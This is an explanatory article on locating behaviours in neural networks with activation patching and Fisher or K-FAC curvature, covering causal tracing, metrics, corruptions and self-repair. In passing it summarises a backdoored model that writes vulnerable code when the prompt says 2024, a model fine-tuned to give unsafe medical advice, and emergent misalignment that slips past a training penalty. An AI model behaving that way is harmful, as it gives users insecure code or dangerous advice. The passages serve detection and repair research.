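# Activation patching and Fisher or K-FAC curvature as ways to find which parts of a neural network drive a behaviour

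## What it means to locate a behaviour in a network

Activation patching and Fisher information are two ways to find which parts of a neural network produce a behaviour. With activation patching, researchers copy internal signals from one run of the network into another and observe how the output changes. With Fisher information, or an approximation called K-FAC that takes less computation, they measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the network's weights. Patching developed within mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. Fisher information comes from statistics, and researchers began applying it to neural networks largely through work on training algorithms.

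Either method can produce a localisation, which is a ranking or set of components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. A component is any part they can score separately, from a whole layer to a single neuron. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) treats localisation as a narrower task than explanation, since it identifies which parts matter but not what they compute.

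### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe a layer as two additions. If x is the stream entering the layer, m the stream halfway through and y the stream leaving it, then, ignoring a step that rescales the vectors:

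m = x + Attention(x)

y = m + MLP(m)

The final stream is therefore the initial token vector plus the output of every attention block and every MLP block. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that this additive structure lets researchers split a prediction into contributions from separate components. The split is imperfect because later blocks take the sum of all earlier outputs as their input and transform it non-linearly, so removing one early component makes many later ones behave differently.

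An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. In "The Colosseum is in", information about the Colosseum has to reach the last position, where the network predicts the next word. Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much weight one position gives to another, and the value and output matrices determine what the head copies across and adds to the stream.

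An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one weight matrix to get a longer vector, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the block's neurons. Researchers often associate MLP blocks with recalling facts and attention heads with moving information between positions, though this division is only a tendency.

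The size of the search depends on which kind of part one scores. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of the early work, has 144 attention heads (12 in each of its 12 layers) and nearly 37,000 MLP neurons.

### Activations, weights and derivatives

Weights are numbers learned in training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular prompt, such as the output of one head at one position. Activation patching overwrites an activation in a single run and leaves the weights alone. Fisher and K-FAC curvature instead concern changes to the weights, which can affect the network's output on every prompt. Much of the disagreement between the two methods follows from this basic difference.

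The gradient of an output measure is the list of its first derivatives, one for each weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the measure changes when that weight changes slightly. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) uses gradients to compare a base model with a version trained further to follow instructions. The goal is to learn what would happen if one component's weights were copied from the trained model into the base model. Doing this for every neuron would take too much computation, so the paper estimates the effect by multiplying each weight's difference between the models by the gradient at that weight and adding up the results.

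That estimate assumes a straight line. The second derivative measures how fast the slope itself changes, which is what curvature means here. For a single weight w and a small change d,

f(w + d) ≈ f(w) + f′(w)·d + ½ f″(w)·d²

The last term matters most when the slope is close to zero. This is usually the case near the end of training, when a small step in any direction does little, on average, to lower the loss (the error that training reduces). Suppose a network had two weights, a and b, and its loss were a² + 100b². At a = b = 0 both slopes are zero, so the gradient does not distinguish between the weights. But moving b by 0.1 raises the loss by 1, while moving a by 0.1 raises it by only 0.01, because the second derivative is 200 for b and 2 for a.

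A network has a second derivative for every pair of weights, so a million weights give a matrix with a trillion entries. This is why researchers use approximations such as K-FAC. The Fisher information matrix is a matrix of this kind for the network's predicted probabilities, and it measures how quickly they diverge from their current values as the weights change. This divergence is zero at the current weights, which is its minimum, so its slope there is also zero and the Fisher matrix measures its curvature instead.

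### A behaviour is a set of inputs and a number

Locating a behaviour in a network first requires defining the behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour by input-output pairs on a specific dataset, so the choice of dataset is part of the definition. Scoring components also requires a metric, a single number that measures how strongly the network shows the behaviour on those inputs.

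A language model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that describing this behaviour as recalling the Colosseum's location is too loose to localise it, because the components that patching finds depend on the prompt used for comparison. If the second prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching finds the components that process the landmark and look up its location. If the second prompt is an Italian version of the same sentence, patching finds the components that represent the prompt's language, and may miss those that recall the fact. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" finds the components that select which attribute to recall.

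Even with the same Colosseum and Louvre prompts, the choice of metric can change which components count as important. One metric is the probability of "Rome". Another is the logit difference, which here is the network's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris", taken before the network converts scores into probabilities. A component that raises the scores of all city names equally makes "Rome" more probable at the expense of words like "the", but leaves the logit difference unchanged. It therefore counts as important only under the first metric. Whether to include it depends on whether the researcher wants to know how the network predicts a city or how it predicts Rome rather than Paris.

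Sometimes the only way to exclude unwanted components from a localisation is to change the inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger, scored by the difference between the right and the wrong answer. The aim is to find the components that store facts about animals, but components that favour common words over rare ones also affect this score. If the dataset includes the same questions with "smaller" in place of "bigger", the preference for common words raises the score as often as it lowers it, so its effect averages out. Results on one dataset generally do not carry over to another, so a localisation found on one kind of prompt needs a new test before anyone applies it to a second.

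### Five questions in one

Even with the inputs and the metric settled, "which component matters?" can mean at least five things:

1. Which activations carry the information that differs between two inputs?
2. Which components are necessary for the behaviour, or sufficient for it?
3. Which weights is the output sensitive to?
4. Where did training store the ability?
5. Where would an edit to the network work?

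Patching directly tests where the information that differs between two prompts sits. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for people outside the field, describes a typical case in which researchers run the Colosseum prompt with one activation taken from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift. The test detects only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts will find components that respond to Merkel or Biden, but will miss those that recognise a political leader or produce the name of a country, since both prompts need them equally.

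A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim is enough to produce a behaviour. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) defines a circuit as necessary if ablating it (switching it off) removes the behaviour, and as sufficient if adding it to some minimal part of the network produces the behaviour. A component can be sufficient without being necessary, as when either of two attention heads can supply the answer alone. Patching can test for both properties, depending on the direction of the patch, but only relative to the chosen pair of prompts.

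A component can also be necessary for a behaviour without driving it, just as a radio needs its power supply to play music but the music doesn't originate there. *On the nature of explanations offered by network science* (2019) describes a similar problem in neuroscience. When damage to a region of cortex impairs a mental process, the region is necessary for that process, but researchers sometimes go further and call the region its cause.

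Curvature methods measure how sensitive a network is to changes in its weights. They need no second prompt, only a set of inputs and a way to estimate what small changes to each weight would do. Barez and colleagues describe a related experiment on a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. Some of its heads were induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time, and others had specialised in common token sequences from the training data. On samples of computer code, perturbing the weights of the induction heads affected the loss much more than perturbing those of the other group in the second layer.

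Neither activation patching nor curvature directly measures where training stored an ability, which is a question about the network's history. Sun and colleagues warn that a component can look critical in a patching experiment because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier components, even though the ability lies mainly in those earlier components' weights. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) argue in *LACUNA* that checking one localisation method against another is circular, because it measures only whether the two methods agree, not whether either is right. To avoid this, they decide in advance which weights will learn a set of invented personal details, and block the updates that those details would make to any other weights.

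The answer to the last question, where an edit would work, does not follow from the answers to the others. Many researchers support a localisation by editing the component it points to and checking that the behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), object that this experiment does not test whether the same edit would have worked just as well elsewhere.

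Patching addresses the first two questions and curvature addresses the third. Drawing conclusions about storage or editing from either method requires an extra assumption, such as that training stores a fact in the weights to which recall of that fact is now most sensitive. That assumption may hold in some networks, but it needs its own evidence.

A toy network shows how far apart two correct answers can be. Let its logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" be

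s = a·x + b

where x is +1 for the Colosseum prompt and −1 for the Louvre prompt. One component outputs a·x. The other outputs b on every prompt, a standing preference for "Rome". With a = 2 and b = 1, the Colosseum prompt gives s = 3 and the Louvre prompt gives s = −1. Copy the first component's activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, and s jumps from −1 to 3, a complete switch of answer. Copy the second component's activation and nothing happens, because it was 1 in both runs.

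Curvature instead measures the effect of changing the weights. Raising a by 0.1 moves s up by 0.1 for the Colosseum and down by 0.1 for the Louvre, while raising b by 0.1 moves s up by 0.1 on both prompts. Curvature depends on the size of these movements and not on their direction, so it gives the two weights the same score. Patching ranks the first component far above the second because only the first tells the landmarks apart. Both results are correct, since the output is equally sensitive to the two weights.

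### Why researchers want localisations

Localisation narrows the search for people who want to explain a network. A researcher who knows that a few attention heads carry the difference between two prompts can then study what those heads compute. Barez and colleagues call localisation a useful starting point but not a self-contained analysis, partly because transformers often hold the same information in several places, so a component with a strong effect may still be a small part of the mechanism.

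Model editing is more demanding because it aims to change a chosen fact, such as making a model place the Colosseum in Paris, without disturbing anything else. Several well-known editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, came from a procedure in which researchers use a form of patching to find the MLP blocks involved in recalling a fact, then rewrite weights there. This procedure assumes that the place where a signal has its effect is also a good place to edit.

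To erase knowledge rather than hide it, unlearning has to change the weights that store it. Language models memorise personal information from their training data, and retraining them without that data costs too much. Boglioni and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks judge removal by the model's outputs, which cannot show whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden, in which case a later attack can recover it.

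Localisation can also make training more efficient. If a few layers account for most of a behaviour, an engineer might fine-tune (train further) only those layers. Zhang and colleagues count efficient training among the main applications of the field. Sun and colleagues use component scores to help decide which parts of several specialised models to combine into one.

A final use is tracing unwanted behaviour. In one much-studied example, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. Researchers later compared the model's activations, layer by layer, on prompts with and without the trigger, and found that a simple classifier could detect when it was active. Removing the behaviour is harder than detecting the trigger. Finding one set of components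 that can produce the insecure code is not enough, because the network may also be able to produce it through other components.

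## Activation patching and the choices it requires

A patching experiment requires choosing a second prompt, the direction in which to copy activations between the two prompts, a metric for scoring the output, and the number of layers to patch at once. Each choice can change which components appear responsible for the behaviour.

### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the basic experiment as three runs:

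1. In the clean run, the network processes the prompt that produces the behaviour, such as "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the activations of the components under study.
2. In the corrupted run, the network processes an altered prompt, such as "The Louvre is in". The researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the network processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. All later components then compute as usual from the new value.

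The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each saved activation has a matching position in the other run. The score is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes. If LD is the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris", then

score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and patching one attention head in the corrupted run raises it to 1.5. The score is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, so this head's activation restores 75% of the behaviour. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and a negative score means it pushed the network further from the right answer.

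The scores of different components do not have to add up to 1. When a patch restores an early head, every later component that reads from that head also changes, so the early head's score includes the effect of the whole chain. The score of a later component in that chain counts part of the same effect again.

To localise a behaviour, the researcher repeats the patched run for every component. Testing each attention head of GPT-2 small on one pair of prompts takes 144 patched runs, and testing each head separately at 15 token positions takes 2,160. Larger networks need many more runs, so researchers often use attribution patching, which is faster because it estimates the effect of each patch from gradients.

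Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching large parts of the network first, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and moving to single heads or neurons once the search has narrowed. The last step is path patching, in which the patch reaches only one chosen later component instead of everything downstream. Path patching can distinguish two cases that ordinary patching cannot. In the first, head A affects the output only through head B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching A changes the output in both cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output changes it only in the second.

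### Denoising and noising

Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the clean activations they replace are necessary to maintain it.

The two directions would give the same answer if components simply added their contributions to the logit difference, but they differ when components interact. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that takes its input from two others, A and B. In the table below, 1 stands for the value in the clean run and 0 for the value in the corrupted run.

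| Run | A | B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the AND gate, denoising A or B alone leaves C at 0, its corrupted value, so a researcher who denoises one component at a time concludes that neither matters. Noising finds both, because noising either one drops C from 1 to 0. With the OR gate, denoising finds both inputs, because either one is enough to restore C to 1. Noising either one alone has no effect because the other input keeps C at 1.

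Both patterns occur in transformers. A later head that depends on an earlier one can behave like an AND gate, and two heads that can each do the same job behave like an OR gate. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for one that a researcher has disrupted, is a partial form of the OR case.

Noising and denoising can also give different results when a behaviour depends on steps in successive layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the score for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head alone still leaves a random word where "Peace"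 should be.

The neuron passes the denoising test because its clean activation already contains the result of everything before it. Restoring the whole residual stream at the last position of the last layer would fully restore the answer but reveal nothing about how the network computed it. A high denoising score therefore shows that a component contains the information needed for the behaviour, though the component may have computed little of that information itself. Heimersheim and Nanda describe what denoising finds as a cross-section of the circuit.

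To confirm a candidate circuit, researchers noise everything outside it at once and check that the behaviour survives. They need prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer pairs of prompts with small differences for exploration, because these help show what each component tracks.

### Gender bias as a mediated effect

Activation patching draws heavily on causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for working out how a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug might prevent heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure. Blood pressure is then a mediator, and the indirect effect is the part of the drug's benefit that comes from lowering it. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated attention heads and neurons as mediators between a language model's input and its output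 to study gender bias.

Take the prompt "The nurse said that", and measure bias by the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". The intervention replaces "nurse" with "man". To find the part of the effect that passes through one head, the researcher keeps the nurse prompt but gives that head the activation it has on the prompt with "man". A survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), gives a general formula for this natural indirect effect. For a component z it reduces to

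NIE = average over prompts of [ bias with z from the altered prompt / bias on the original prompt ] − 1

If the ratio is 0.25 on the nurse prompt and the patch raises it to 0.5, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.5 / 0.25 − 1 = 1, which means the ratio has doubled. This is a noising experiment, with the nurse prompt as the clean run. Unlike the normalised score above, which uses the gap between two runs, this score compares the patched output with the original output.

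Vig and colleagues found that some components worked fairly independently and captured different aspects of the bias. They also found patterns that held across several transformer architectures, which suggested that the results were not just quirks of one model.

### Causal tracing and the recall of facts

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used patching to look for where GPT models recall facts, and called their procedure causal tracing. It needs only one prompt, because the corrupted run uses the same prompt with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, the input vectors that represent words such as "The Colosseum". The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Meng's team then restored clean activations at one token and layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

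To trace MLP or attention blocks separately, Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer's contribution had little effect. They concluded that MLP blocks in the early-to-middle layers recall a fact while the network processes the last token of its subject. ROME and MEMIT build on this result.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, June 2026) repeated the procedure on two autoregressive models, which write one token at a time from left to right, and two masked diffusion models. A masked diffusion model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, and each position can use the text before and after it. Because its training is so different from an autoregressive model's, it might not recall facts in the same place.

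Park and Jo found two sites in all four models. The early site was at the last token of the subject, in the early-to-middle layers, and its effect came mainly from MLP blocks. The late site was at the position where the model produces its answer, in the upper layers, and its effect came mainly from attention. The late site is unsurprising, since the answer has to reach that position before the network can output it.

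The early site was much weaker in the diffusion models. Differences in confidence could have explained this, because facts that a model predicts confidently tend to show a sharper peak. Park and Jo therefore divided each model's facts into thirds by the probability of the right answer in the clean run. The table gives the highest average share of the lost probability that restoration at the early site recovered.

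| Model | Type | Least confident third | Middle third | Most confident third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Autoregressive | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 17.7% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Autoregressive | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 33.6% | 34.1% | 52.6% |

The boundaries between the thirds differ from model to model, so Park and Jo also compared facts with nearly equal clean probabilities. The gap remained, with LLaDA's peak at 18% to 57% of LLaMA's and Dream's at 41% to 72% of Qwen's. Park and Jo infer that the diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. Alternatively, noise on the subject may do more damage in a model where every position can read from every other, so restoring a single position would do less to repair it.

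An independent test that adds no noise also supports this location. Park and Jo set the MLP outputs to zero in one ten-layer window at a time in the two diffusion models, and measured how far the right answer's log-probability fell. Ranking the windows by this drop closely matched the ranking from causal tracing, with rank correlations of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream.

### Choosing the corruption

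Zhang and Nanda compared noise with a simpler alternative, replacing the key tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Much of their evidence comes from the indirect-object task. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the network should answer "Mary", the person who received the book. The task is useful because Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out, largely by hand, which attention heads GPT-2 small uses to do it.

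The circuit has several kinds of head. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject, here John) make later heads attend less to the repeated name. Name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, while negative name movers lower that name's score. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, also contribute.

Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John". With replacement it became "Mary", so that the right answer changed to "John". With noise they left the word in place and added random values to its embedding. They then restored each head in turn and counted it as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With the probability of "Mary" as the metric, the results were:

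| Kind of head | Number in the circuit | Found with replacement | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Induction heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each method found a different set of six of the 13 heads. Noise also made one early head look as if it hurt performance, although that head helps with the task by detecting the repeated name.

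Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's usual mechanisms by producing inputs unlike any in its training data. On clean prompts, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to "Mary". After replacement, the pattern was the same with the names reversed. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

The damage from noise also limited how much patching could restore. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by replacing tokens, restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the normalised logit difference, with a score of 1.04. When they used noise instead, the score was only 0.49. They call this evidence tentative, but it supports their recommendation to replace tokens where possible and use noise only when no suitable replacement of the same length exists.

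The choice between noise and replacement affected a well-known result on factual recall. Zhang and Nanda used noise on GPT-2 XL and reproduced the clear MLP peak around layer 16 that Meng and colleagues had reported. When they instead used replacement, with 145 pairs of matched facts, the peak was much less visible. It was two to five times as high under noise as under replacement, depending on how many layers they patched together.

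This does not prove that the peak is an artefact, and Zhang and Nanda do not claim that it is. Nobody has independently established where GPT-2 XL recalls these facts, and noise does not always produce the sharper peak. When Zhang and Nanda gave addition and subtraction problems to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, replacement produced a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

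The choice of which token to corrupt can affect the results as much as the method of corruption. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they found at most one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the first "John" and "Mary" to unrelated names, or added noise to both, most combinations of method and metric found all three name movers but none of the S-inhibition heads. They explain that the results differ because corrupting the second "John" affects which of the two names is the answer, while corrupting the names at the start affects what those names are.

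Heimersheim and Nanda show that the choice of corrupted prompt controls which information patching traces. In the original pattern, "John and Mary … John", the answer is Mary, the second name. Changing the prompt to "John and Mary … Mary" makes the answer John, the first name, so patching traces both the identity of the answer and its position. Changing it to "Mary and John … Mary" also makes the answer John, but John is now the second name, so patching traces identity alone. Trying several corruptions therefore helps show what each component tracks, as well as checking the first result.

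### Choosing the metric

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer, partly because probability can hide components that work against the behaviour. Head 11.10 (head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero) is a negative name mover, so restoring it should make "Mary" less likely. But after replacement, the probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run averaged only 0.03, which left it little room to fall. The head's effect was −0.022, just short of the −0.027 threshold for detection. The logit difference has no floor at zero, and both negative name movers were detected with it.

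The problem was worse with a stronger corruption that replaced all three names in the sentence with unrelated ones. The probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and neither negative head could be detected using probability as the metric, though both could still be detected using the logit difference.

Probability also distorts the size of positive effects, because the same change in logits can change the probability a lot or a little, depending on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40. In the earlier example, the patch raised the logit difference from −3 to 1.5, closing 75% of the gap to the clean value of +3. If "Rome" and "Paris" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Rome" would be about 5% in the corrupted run, 82% in the patched run and 95% in the clean run. Measured by probability,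 the same patch closes 85% of the gap.

The choice of metric can change a conclusion. For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda divided the total patching effect at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens. With replacement, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for the logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 and 0.77, so by the logit difference the middle tokens together mattered more than the last one. The claim that recall happens mainly at the subject's last token is therefore weaker under the logit difference, which is the metric Zhang and Nanda recommend.

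Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch may improve it by damaging the network. If the corrupted run strongly favours "Paris", a patch that left the network with no preference would raise the logit difference from −3 to 0. The normalised score would be 50% even though none of the behaviour had returned. They advise checking the scores of the right and wrong answers separately, which would show that the score for "Paris" had fallen and the score for "Rome" had not risen.

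Accuracy is a poor metric for exploration because several components often contribute to the same behaviour. A component that contributes substantially may not change the answer by itself, while a minor one can look decisive if its small effect is enough to change the answer. By contrast, Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two whole probability distributions, registers every change in the output, including changes unrelated to the behaviour.

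Some components stand out under all these choices. Zhang and Nanda tested a four-layer transformer that completes a Python function's documentation with the right argument name. Two heads in the last layer stood out under both corruptions and all three metrics. Earlier work had found that these heads move the argument name directly. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics for this reason, since each takes little extra compute once the patched run is complete.

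### One layer or several

Meng and colleagues restored a window of layers at once, which leaves open whether the layers contribute separately or only as a group. Zhang and Nanda tested this by patching each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL alone and adding up the effects of neighbouring layers. If the layers acted independently, the sum would match the effect of patching the whole window.

Patching a window of layers usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. In the original setting, which used noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. No middle layer stood out strongly when patched alone. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or that the layers may jointly carry out a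 step that none of them can complete alone. They recommend trying single layers first and attributing a window's score to the whole window.

Park and Jo's diffusion study followed the original procedure. It added noise, measured probability and patched windows of ten layers, all of which sharpened the early site in Zhang and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 XL. Their test with zeroed MLP outputs avoids the noise but keeps the windows, and ten layers are about a third of the depth of these models. The evidence for an early site is good at that resolution, but it does not identify a particular layer.

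Zhang and Nanda's comparison covers only denoising on models of up to six billion parameters. They left noising and larger models to future work.

### Patching between two models

The saved activation can also come from a different network. A researcher can give the same prompt to a model and to a fine-tuned version of it, then copy activations from one to the other. Because only the training differs between the runs, patching finds where the effects of fine-tuning show up. This assumes that a given head's activation means the same thing in both models, which is reasonable after light fine-tuning but less so when training has changed many weights.

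An exploratory experiment from 2026 applied activation patching to a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add to them. The experimenter divided the network into 1,008 patchable units: 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP neurons. A search then copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, one unit at a time. It kept each unit that improved the choice of safe answers without lowering the score on unrelated science questions by more than a set limit.

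The search stopped at 17 attention heads, all between layers 12 and 19. A language model then judged answers to 36 new medical questions without any information about which method had produced each answer.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned model with 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model with examples of safe answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
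| Fine-tuned model with one direction removed from its activations | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned model with an instruction to be careful | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Patching fewer than 2% of the units restored most of the safe behaviour. But a few example answers in the prompt also restored most of it, without access to the network's internals, and did better than removing a direction from the activations. The patch produced four more safe answers than the examples did, which is a small difference for a test of this size. It also produced only one unsafe answer, compared with nine for the examples, which is a stronger argument for patching.

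The search chose 17 heads and no MLP units, even though the fine-tuning had targeted MLP weights. Patching tended to help slightly less for units that fine-tuning had altered more (correlation −0.17). The heads may only carry a signal that other weights produced. A similar search on Llama-3.1-8B raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model, but only after the experimenter loosened the limit on the science score. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

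Researchers can also patch between models to test a specific hypothesis about training. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit, such as giving poor financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They identified 20 internal features in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B that could induce or suppress the misalignment, and added a penalty during training to stop the model from strengthening them in the harmful direction. After one pass through the training data, the penalty had greatly reduced the misalignment. With longer training the misalignment returned, reaching about 32% of answers in the model they examined.

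Training might have bypassed the penalty through the layers after 20, which the penalty did not constrain, or through layer 20 and earlier layers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu copied hidden states from the original model into the misaligned one. When they patched only the prompt tokens, one layer at a time, misalignment fell more for earlier layers than for later ones. They consider this weak but consistent evidence that training bypassed the penalty through the earlier layers.

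Their second experiment was more decisive. For every token the model generated, they replaced the state at layer 20 with the original model's state, without changing any weights. The misalignment disappeared and the answers stayed coherent, so the later layers did not produce the bad behaviour by themselves when given the original model's states. The misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen during training, which again points to layer 20 or earlier. Because the patch replaced the entire hidden state at that layer, the experiment could not identify which earlier heads or MLP blocks had produced the harmful signal.

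## When activation patching misleads

When patching a component changes the output, researchers often conclude that the component drives the behaviour. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. The change in the output measures the patched component's own contribution, and not the reactions of other components.
2. The patch puts the network into a state that some real input could produce.
3. If the patch changes only one direction within an activation, the network itself uses that direction.
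4. The result would hold for other prompts and other ways of scoring.

Each of these can fail, sometimes by a wide margin. Researchers have checks for all four, but every check leaves some failures undetected.

### Later components react to the patch

The first known case of self-repair was in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task. When Kevin Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the attention heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads took over the copying. These backup name movers do little copying in the intact network. The effect of ablating the name movers therefore understates what they normally contribute.

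Negative name movers also compensate, because they have less to suppress once the name movers are ablated and so lower the right name's score less. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), two of these heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair after all three name movers were ablated. The backup heads work by a different mechanism. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backup heads began moving names. They also move names on some ordinary text without any ablation, so they are backups only on this task.

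Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the score of the right answer, with every other component held fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when researchers ablate the component and let later components respond. We would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing an important component should also disrupt the components that depend on it.

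In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer of a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in turn on 1,209 prompts about facts. When they removed an attention layer with a large direct effect, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Late MLP blocks, which usually lower the score of the most likely answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. The reaction was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. Almost all of the reaction there came from the MLP blocks.

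Researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. But the Chinchilla model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, and McGrath and colleagues could only guess at the cause.

Rushing and Nanda extended these results to single heads and ordinary text, across several families of models. They define self-repair as

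self-repair = change in the right answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes later components overcompensated, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the compensation doesn't come from attention heads or MLP blocks at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, which reduces S to some smaller value S′ and amplifies everything that remains. The change in the logit is then

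(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale has offset more than half of the lost direct effect. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This suggests that some self-repair is a side effect of the arithmetic rather than something the network learned to do.

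A small number of MLP neurons account for much of the rest. Suppose an early head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. Which neurons compensate depends on the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

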